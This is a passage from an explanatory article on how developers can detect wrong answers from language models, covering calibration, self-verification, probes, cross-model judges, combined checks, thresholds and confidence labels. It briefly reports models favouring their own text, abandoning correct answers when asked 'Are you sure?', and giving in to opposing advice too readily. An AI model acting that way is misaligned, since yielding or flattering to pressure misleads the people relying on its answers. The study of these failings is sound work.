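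Xie and colleagues tested the argument on Qwen3-4B, a small open model already trained with reinforcement learning. They trained it further on the same data in three ways: supervised training on labels and the model's own correct solutions; GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning; and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives averages over seven tasks.

| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
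|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised training clearly improved the confidence signal, although its data came from the same seven tasks and included practice at judging answers. The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning damages that signal. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, made confidence less reliable, but AUROC barely changed and calibration error fell slightly. They attribute the lower error to higher accuracy. The model had already been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the results also can't show what that first round did.

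Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide better evidence that later training can harm calibration. They compared their six open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Accuracy on exam questions rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but calibration error rose by 13.1. This training usually combines supervised and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show which one increased the calibration error.

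Poor calibration makes a confidence cutoff hard to use. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B search for passages whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a cutoff. Most of its confidence values were close to 0 or 1, so raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions it searched for from 25% to 31%. After supervised training, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. With a cutoff of 0.7, the trained model searched for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the improvement from always searching.

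Developers can also train models directly to judge answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that after such training, even small models became much better at checking their own solutions and those of other models. It also found that the trained models needed far fewer tokens to solve a problem.

### What kind of ceiling this is

A model may approve its own error because it lacks the knowledge to notice it, because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it when judging the answer, or because it favours its own text. These causes have different remedies, and more than one can apply to the same error.

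Missing knowledge seems to account for many of Gemma's errors. When Gemma rejected a wrong answer, it gave a different one 97% of the time, but only about a third of its changed answers were right. The second attempt raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. The comparison with recognition suggests that a model can sometimes reject an answer without knowing the right one. But if the model doesn't know the fact at all, rewording the request to judge its answer won't help. This may be the case for errors that it repeats in every sampled answer.

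There is also evidence that models can encode a correct answer but give a wrong one. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examines Minerva-7B's replies to 125 prompts that contained a falsehood. The model went along with the falsehood in 29 replies, but in 25 of those the researchers could read the true answer from its middle layers. This is one small model, and 18 of the 29 errors came from prompts that took the falsehood for granted, so the share could be very different for ordinary questions.

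The experiment with Gemma provides weaker evidence of unreported knowledge. Gemma changed 856 wrong answers, and the researchers tried to predict which of the new answers would be right. Gemma's stated confidence and verdict didn't help, but the probe at the line break reached an AUROC of 0.61, only modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Unlike the 0.986, this figure measures how well the probe predicts correctness.

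Reading activations might recover some of this unreported knowledge, as Kale's probes did when they outperformed the percentages that small models stated. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses gradients instead, which measure how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the probability of a given reply. The method compares a new question's gradients with the average gradients for questions that the model answered correctly, wrongly or declined to answer. A small classifier then predicts the result. On four sets of questions and eleven small open models, the AUROC was 0.78–0.86, and the method beat confidence-based signals by 3–8 percentage points.

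Grad Detect computes gradients for a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", rather than for the model's finished answer. This makes it a pre-generation check, so it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

Some of what a probe detects may also be visible in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on the first 48 tokens of a solution, before the model had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a simple classifier that used only the words. But a language model trained to read the same words did better than the simple classifier, and the probe did not beat it across questions. A developer without access to activations may therefore get a similar signal by training a model to read the text.

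Bias towards a model's own text is the hardest cause to measure, because a judge that shares the author's gaps in knowledge can look biased. The experiments with labels show that the bias exists, because they kept the answer the same. The bias also depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on revising text to follow instructions that a program could check, and found little or no favouritism. Earlier studies found favouritism most clearly when models scored the quality of free-form writing. Who wrote the text may matter less when a model has a definite rule to check.

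### Telling the model to look for errors

One simple remedy is to tell the model that something may be wrong. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often models correct an error in their own output with how often they correct the same error when it comes from a user. The "blind spot" is the percentage by which the correction rate falls when the error is the model's own. It was 41% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Across 14 open models, the average was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

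The word likely works because it often comes before a correction in the text models learned from. But in these tests, there was always an error to find. In normal use, most answers may be right, and a prompt that makes a model doubt everything can lead it to change right answers to wrong ones.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" With 20 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. But if a model with Gemma's accuracy abandoned 20% of its correct answers, it would lose 151 of every 755 and have to correct 151 of its 245 errors to break even. Critiquing the model's reasoning without suggesting that the answer was wrong caused few or no such losses.

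Models can also give too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other. By Bayes' rule, the model should still give its own option a probability of

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer. In the experiment with latitudes, Kumaran and colleagues found that the models reacted much more strongly to opposing advice than this rule allows. A model can therefore be stubborn when left alone and give in too easily when challenged.

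Checking for errors separately from writing the answer may help. *Knowing When to Critique* (2025) added the instruction "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to the prompts of eight question-answering methods, and all eight got worse. The paper's own method, which has a separate agent examine the finished answer, avoided this problem.

A more specific test seems to work even better. Jin and colleagues took each answer that a model had approved and had the same model solve the problem again without seeing it. If the two answers disagreed, the model had to name a visible detail that would settle which was right, such as which side of the body a finding was on. Then, in a fresh prompt that included neither answer, it looked for that detail. The system kept the approval only if the observation supported the original answer. With this test, the share of wrong answers that were approved was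 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only solved the problem again. Errors that the model repeated on the second attempt were common, and the test can't catch them without help from another check.

### Using a different model as the judge

Another model may have different knowledge and should not be biased toward the first model's text. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 open models on nine kinds of task. It measured "verifier gain", the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. For Gemma's trivia answers, the gain is 82% minus 75.5%, or about 6 percentage points.

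Checking helped most when the judge came from a different model family, less when it came from the same family, and least when a model judged its own answers. The more the judge's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more wrong answers it approved. Training for reasoning made models better at judging answers from other families but more likely to approve their own errors.

Models may approve their own mistakes partly because they have already corrected the ones they can find while writing the answer. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If a model has already made these corrections, the remaining errors are the ones it tends to miss, so a second look by the same model adds little, even if it doesn't favour its own work.

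How much judging helps also depends on the task. A judge can check a completed Sudoku far more easily than it can solve one, and judging also helped in mathematics. Checking a fact from memory requires much the same knowledge as answering the question, so judging helped less there. For a question about parental leave, a second model without the company's documents would probably add very little.

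The benefit of a second judge depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose another model approved Gemma's answers at the same rates as Gemma, but its mistakes were independent of Gemma's. For every 1,000 questions, both models would approve about 725 right answers and 114 wrong ones, so 86% of the answers they both approved would be right. If the second model made exactly the same mistakes as Gemma, that share would stay at 82%.

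*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree on the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Weaker models probably pulled the vote down too, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

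These results suggest that better models will make fewer errors, but that other models will be less likely to notice the ones that remain. None of these studies tests that prediction on the strongest models of late 2026.

### Whether a model knows its own answers best

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found little sign that a model has an advantage in judging its own answers, even though it could have private information about how it reached them. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Because Qwen was also better at answering the questions, the researchers repeated the test without showing the models the answers they were judging. The two models then did about equally well, and neither had an advantage in predicting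 its own correctness.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that such tests hide a small advantage. Models often get the same questions right, so a model that can predict its own success will also predict another's. The researchers trained probes on three models' activations and looked only at questions that one model got right and another got wrong. On factual questions, a probe on the model's own activations did about 5% better than the best probe on another model's, but in mathematics it had no advantage. The probes used activations from the question alone, so the result doesn't cover judging a finished answer.

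Experience with graded answers seems to matter much more than private information. Xiao and colleagues compared several ways to predict whether Gemma 3 27B's answers to exam questions were right.

| Predictor | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, P(True) | 0.707 | 0.197 |
| Gemma, stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3-32B, stated confidence | 0.725 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-32B, shown five similar graded answers | 0.796 | 0.119 |
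| Qwen3-8B, trained on Gemma's graded answers | 0.811 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' graded answers | 0.865 | 0.029 |

Asking another model to judge Gemma's answers, without showing it graded examples, worked no better than asking Gemma. Graded examples made the outside judge better, and training on many of them helped most, even though the trained judge was much smaller than Gemma. A checker given the question and the answer can therefore exceed the low AUROC of Gemma's self-rating.

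The best predictor needed roughly 10,000 graded answers from each of the eight models. It worked on models that were not in its training data, but less well on new kinds of questions. Xiao and colleagues had to rescale its scores, using graded answers from 5% of a new question set, to make it as well calibrated as a predictor trained on that set.

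## Choosing and combining checks, and setting a threshold

The best predictor of Gemma's errors was trained on thousands of graded answers. A developer choosing checks also needs graded answers, but far fewer. The developer first decides which errors matter most, then labels a sample of real answers and scores each check on it. Next, the developer combines the checks that help, sets a threshold for flagging an answer, and tests the result on answers not used in any of the earlier steps.

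### Matching checks to errors

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence from the question alone | Answers on subjects the model knows little about | A slip on an easy question, such as a famous author's birth year |
| Similarity scores from the search | Searches that found nothing on the subject | Passages on the right subject that don't answer the question |
| Sufficient context | Answers written without enough evidence | Evidence that the model ignored or misread, and false sources |
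| Support rating | Invented details and contradictions of the passages | Errors copied from a source |
| Answer uncertainty | Answers that change from one run to the next | The same wrong answer every time |
| Self-rating | Errors the model recognises on a second look | Errors it lacks the knowledge to notice, and many others |
| A different model as judge | Errors that only the first model makes | Errors both models make, and company facts neither knows |

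In Alex's company, the worst error might be an invented rule, such as needing the regional director's approval. A support rating is the obvious check for that, and comparing repeated answers could also help. If the main problem is outdated policies, none of these checks will help much, and the company would do better to update its documents.

### Labelling a sample

The sample should consist of real questions from the system's users. A person should mark whether each answer is right and, separately, whether the passages support it, and should give refusals their own label.

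When estimating a check's catch rate, the number of errors in the sample matters more than the number of answers. If a check catches 14 of 20 errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If it catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60–78%. In a system with a 5% error rate, finding 100 errors requires labelling about 2,000 answers. A smaller sample can still show that a check is useless or that its scores are reversed.

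Labelling answers with a program saves time, but bad labels can make every check look useless. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four checks on two small models' answers to questions about common misconceptions. A program graded each answer by comparing its words with those of right and wrong reference answers. It marked about 60% of the models' answers correct, although published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%. With these labels, all four checks had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.59. On trivia questions, which were graded a different way, the same checks scored between 0.69 and 0.89.

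The trivia labels may also be unreliable. According to them, the two models' accuracy was 6.0% and 2.5%, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that a somewhat larger Llama model answered 63.6% of questions from the same dataset correctly without searching. Part of the gap may come from right answers that the program marked wrong because of their wording. Reading 50 of the program's labels by hand would probably have shown whether this happened.

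### What published rankings can tell a developer

Using whichever check did best in a published test would be easier than running the comparison. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six checks on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation came first with an AUROC of 0.688, followed by self-consistency (agreement among repeated answers) at 0.638 and an entailment model at 0.584.

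The order of the top two checks depends on how their scores are averaged. The answers come from three sets of 50 questions, and the models got 2.5% of one set wrong, 74% of another and 93% of the third. If every combination of model and question set counts equally, self-consistency leads with a mean AUROC of 0.686 to 0.627, but the difference is not statistically significant. Much of that lead comes from an AUROC of 0.932 on the easiest set, where only 5 of 200 answers were wrong.

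It is also unclear what the self-evaluation score measures. Cherif first describes a method in which the model rates each of its claims from 1 to 10, but later attributes the results to the similarity between several responses.

Three of the six checks tended to give higher error scores to right answers than to wrong ones. Cherif reversed their scores before reporting the results, and used the same 600 answers to decide which checks' scores to reverse. One of the three, which searches for outside evidence, had an AUROC of 0.454 over all the answers after the reversal, and would have had 0.546 without it.

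Mittal and Mittal's trivia results show how much a ranking can change between two models of the same size. The table gives AUROC with 95% intervals.

| Check | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.72 (0.57–0.84) | 0.89 (0.82–0.95) |
| Word overlap between repeated answers | 0.84 (0.75–0.91) | 0.87 (0.77–0.97) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 (0.50–0.86) | 0.89 (0.80–0.96) |
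| Contradictions between repeated answers | 0.72 (0.54–0.88) | 0.86 (0.72–0.96) |

Semantic entropy came last with Llama and first with Qwen, but this is weak evidence for Mittal and Mittal's conclusion that the ranking inverts. Only 12 of the labeled answers from Llama and 5 from Qwen were right, and the intervals overlap heavily within each column. Two unrelated rankings of four checks would disagree this strongly about one time in six.

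These samples are too small to establish which check is best, even for small models, and they provide little evidence about large ones. They do show that, on a particular model and kind of question, a check can be worthless or can tend to score wrong answers above right ones. A very simple check also seems worth including in the comparison, because counting shared words did about as well here as the more elaborate methods, probably because the answers were short.

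### Letting the labelled answers set the weights

Logistic regression can learn a weight for each signal from the labelled answers. With two signals, the formula is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs + wc))

where c is the self-rating, s is 1 if the passages are sufficient and 0 if they aren't, and a, b and w are the numbers that the regression learns. Suppose these come out as −2, 1 and 3. An answer with a self-rating of 0.8 then has an 80% chance of being right if the passages are sufficient and a 60% chance if they aren't. If the system releases answers with a chance of at least 70%, the self-rating has to reach 0.62 with sufficient passages and 0.95 without them.

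Joren and colleagues combined these two signals. For open models, they used P(True) as the self-rating, computed from 20 sampled answers and repeated requests for a verdict. For commercial models, where that many requests would have cost too much, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. A smaller rater judged whether the passages were sufficient. It read them in pieces of 1,600 tokens and approved them if any piece was sufficient, so it could reject sufficient passages when the necessary facts were in different pieces.

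Combining the sufficiency verdict with the self-rating raised selective accuracy by up to 2–10% compared with the self-rating alone, on models from 2024. The gain was over 10% for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA at the strictest cutoffs, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of the questions. The combination neither helped nor hurt Gemma on MuSiQue, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time, because the regression gave the sufficiency verdict a weight of zero.

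### Weights chosen by hand

*AB-RAG* combines three signals with weights that its author chose by hand:

confidence = 0.7 × certainty + 0.05 × similarity + 0.25 × spread

Certainty is the average token probability or, when token probabilities are unavailable, the agreement among three sampled answers. Similarity is how close the answer's vector is to the evidence's vector. Spread is the variance of the passages' re-ranking scores.

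The similarity signal was meant to measure whether the evidence supports the answer, but with Claude Haiku its AUROC was only 0.353 on one dataset and 0.374 on another. The answers were often a name or a few words, while the passages were much longer, so comparing their vectors mostly measures the difference in length. Three other versions of the signal scored between 0.313 and 0.398. An entailment check would test support more directly.

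The first version of the spread signal lowered confidence when the passages' scores varied widely, on the assumption that the search results were unreliable in those cases. Its AUROC with Claude was 0.427. Wide variation more often meant that the search had separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones, so the author reversed the signal, which raised the AUROC to 0.573. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the reversed signal scored 0.429, so the reversal made the signal worse for that model.

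Certainty alone did better than the combined score in all four tests. On trivia with Claude Haiku, certainty had an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.733 for the combined score, though the two figures may come from different rounds of retrieval. With three sampled answers and the published weights, the other two signals can't affect the decision at the default cutoff of 0.6, because confidence is at least 0.7 when all three answers agree and at most 0.58 when only two do. Some of the confidence values in the paper are impossible with these weights, so the experiments may have used different ones.

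### Confidence from checked evidence

In the system that Knafou and colleagues entered in a competition, the model has to quote a passage for every claim it makes. A separate program checks that the quotation is in the passage, and entailment models check that it supports the claim. The program normally accepts an answer only when at least two different passages contain approved claims, and computes the confidence from this record.

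The claims were well checked, but the confidence score was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When the system worked through each question once, the score's AUROC was 0.463, though this figure is very uncertain because only 6 of the 64 answers were wrong. Of the 13 answers with a confidence below 50 out of 100, 12 were right. Knafou and colleagues explain that the score measures how much evidence the system read, not how well that evidence supports the answer. For example, a version that used several attempts was asked what food Hannibal Lecter is associated with. It answered "fava beans" with a confidence of 100, although its own quotation also mentioned the liver that the reference answer required.

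Comparing separate attempts worked better. The system answered each question up to four times, and each new search excluded the passages it had already seen. Knafou and colleagues wrote a rule that gives full confidence when at least two attempts independently reach the same answer. The rule raised the system's result on the competition's score for confidence from 0.49 to 0.70. They wrote it after studying the errors on the same 64 questions, so the gain is likely to be smaller on new questions.

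### Working out a threshold

A combined score still needs a threshold below which the system flags an answer. Suppose that at some threshold a check catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of right answers. The share of flagged answers that are wrong depends heavily on how common errors are.

| Out of 1,000 answers | 200 errors | 50 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 140 | 35 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 15 |
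| Right answers flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Answers kept | 780 | 870 |
| Error rate among kept answers | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| False alarms among flags | 36% | 73% |

With 200 errors, the check lowers the error rate from 20% to 7.7%, and most of the flags are correct. With 50 errors, it lowers the rate from 5% to 1.7%, but 73% of the flags are false alarms.

Whether the check is worth using depends on the cost of reviews and of unnoticed errors. Suppose it costs $2 to have a person review a flagged answer, and the reviewer corrects every error. If an unnoticed error costs the company $20, the check lowers the total cost from $4,000 to $1,640 with 200 errors, and from $1,000 to $560 with 50. If an unnoticed error costs only $5, the check still saves money with 200 errors, but with 50 it raises the cost from $250 to $335.

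When the score is well calibrated, these costs determine the threshold. A $2 review is worthwhile if the chance of a $20 error is above 10%, so the system should flag every answer with a confidence below 0.9. For a $5 error, the threshold would be 0.6. If the score is badly calibrated, the developer can instead calculate the total cost of each possible threshold on the labelled sample and pick the cheapest.

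The system also needs a rule for answers that have no score. For example, one probe in the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) returns an invalid score if the model's activations are unavailable. Flagging such an answer is safer than releasing it.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

A second check can catch some of the errors that the first one misses. In the example with 200 errors, the first check leaves 720 right answers and 60 wrong ones. If a second check has the same rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it catches 42 of the 60 errors and flags another 72 right answers. The system keeps 666 answers, of which 18, or 2.7%, are wrong.

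Now suppose the second check misses all 60 errors that the first check missed, but its false alarms are still independent. It flags 72 more right answers, and the system keeps 708 answers, of which 60 are wrong. The error rate is then 8.5%, higher than the 7.7% with one check.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of a shared blind spot. The researchers tested five signals on 200 specialist medical questions with Qwen2.5-32B, which lacked the knowledge to answer most of them. Three signals came from the probabilities of the answer options, one from agreement among five sampled answers, and one from the model's stated confidence. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.52, and the other four had about 0.39. The model often gave the same wrong answer in every sample. All five signals depend on the same model's knowledge,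 so combining them is unlikely to make up for gaps in that knowledge.

Checks that use different information are more likely to miss different errors. Sufficient context depends on the passages and self-rating depends on the model, which may be why combining them helped Joren and colleagues. To test directly whether a second check adds anything, the developer can take the errors that the first check missed in the labelled sample and count how many the second catches. If it catches hardly any, it isn't worth adding, however good its AUROC is.

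### Testing on fresh answers

Results on the labelled sample will look too good, because the developer has used it to choose the checks, their direction, their weights and the threshold. The methods can also have their own settings. Pawar and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings for grouping similar answers and training their classifiers, and the choice materially changed AUROC for some methods and datasets. A developer should therefore set aside part of the sample at the start and use that part only once, at the end.

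The final test needs to be large enough to support the developer's claim. If 60 released answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. Showing that it is below 2% takes about 150 released answers with no errors.

A threshold chosen on one kind of question may also fail on another. Cherif chose thresholds on one set of questions, applied them to another, and measured the results by F1, averaged over the six checks. Thresholds from the set where 93% of answers were wrong scored 0.85 on that set and 0.06 on the set where 2.5% were wrong. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.96 on the first set and 0.05 on the second, so the thresholds did worse than that on the first and were almost useless on the second.

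Calibration varies just as much. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) measured the calibration error of 13 signals for GPT-4o. The signal based on similarity between the vectors of repeated answers had an error of 0.04 on one benchmark and 0.65 on another. Training a check on labelled answers doesn't remove the problem. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of error-detection methods, finds that more training often improves results on familiar data but makes the check work less well on other models and subjects. The developer should therefore repeat the test whenever the model, the documents or the kind of question changes.

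### What to do with a flagged answer

What the system should do next depends on why it flagged the answer. If the passages didn't contain enough information, it can search again. If they did but don't support the answer, another search is less likely to help, so the system can remove the unsupported claim, have the model write a new answer or pass the case to a person.

The system in *AB-RAG* searches repeatedly, starting with five passages and adding five more whenever confidence is below the threshold, for up to three rounds. With Claude Haiku on 200 trivia questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 35.5% to 40.0%, with an average of 1.81 rounds. The 95% interval around the 40.0% runs from 33.5% to 47.0%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A stricter threshold raised the average to 2.88 rounds without further improvement. On questions that need several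 linked facts, the first threshold raised the share only from 32.5% to 33.0%.

Declining to answer would have made a bigger difference in that test. After the last round, 61 of the 200 answers were still below the threshold, and none of them matched the reference. Withholding them would have raised accuracy from 40.0% to 57.6% while answering 70% of the questions. It would have discarded slightly more correct answers than this count shows, because exact matching marks "Wichita, Kansas" wrong when the reference is "Wichita".

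Searching only when the model is unsure can fail if the model doesn't know when it needs help. She et al. compared the value of retrieval with the quality of Qwen2.5-32B's confidence signal on three sets of 500 medical questions.

| Questions | Right without retrieval | Right with retrieval every time | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| Broader health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
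| Specialist | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

The confidence signal was good on the two sets where retrieval made little difference, but no better than guessing on the specialist questions, where retrieval helped most. On a sample of 200 specialist questions, searching only when confidence was low answered 17.5–19.0% correctly, depending on the signal, compared with 27.0% for searching every time. Five methods for correcting the confidence scores did not help.

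She and her colleagues recommend searching every time when nobody has tested the confidence signal on the questions at hand. That seems sensible for specialist questions, where retrieval fixed 66 answers and made 13 correct ones wrong. Even a perfect rule for when to search would have reached about 28% accuracy, barely more than the 26.0% from always searching. On the broader questions, always searching slightly reduced accuracy.

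The researchers also tested five much larger models from 2026 on 200 questions from each set, using their stated confidence. On the specialist questions, AUROC ranged from 0.41 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Plus. The researchers say the pattern holds for all five models, but for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, stated confidence was not a useful signal on the exam questions either. The other three fell from 0.82–0.87 on the exam questions to 0.53–0.61 on the specialist questions.

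Sending a flagged answer to a person makes sense when an error could do serious harm and someone who can recognise it is available. The reviewer should see the doubtful claim beside the closest passage, so they don't have to reread everything. If 73% of the flags are false alarms, reviewers may start approving answers without reading them. A company can test for this by adding a few known errors to the queue.

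### Showing confidence to readers

A system can also release a doubtful answer with a warning and let the reader decide. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested how people react to such labels. They showed 5,151 American adults who use generative AI a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either correct or incorrect, about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw no label, some saw sources, and others saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%".

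The labels had small effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so a label unrelated to the truth affected people's judgement about as much as the truth did. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected their trust in the chatbot, but correctness had a very large effect. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell slightly more among people who had seen a high-confidence label, by 0.57 points compared with 0.41. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be better for labels to err on the side of caution.

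The experiment measured opinions about a single screenshot, and participants had nothing to decide. It also assigned high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether an accurate signal would help people catch errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments that did measure decisions. In one, people accepted more of an AI system's advice when it displayed high confidence, but their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the system. In another, cautious wording led people to accept fewer answers but didn't make their judgments more accurate.

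Readers also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

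One participant suggested highlighting the part of an answer that is in doubt. For the question about parental leave, the chatbot could highlight the mention of the regional director's approval and add that no document mentions it. An employee would then know what to ask about, however they interpret percentages.
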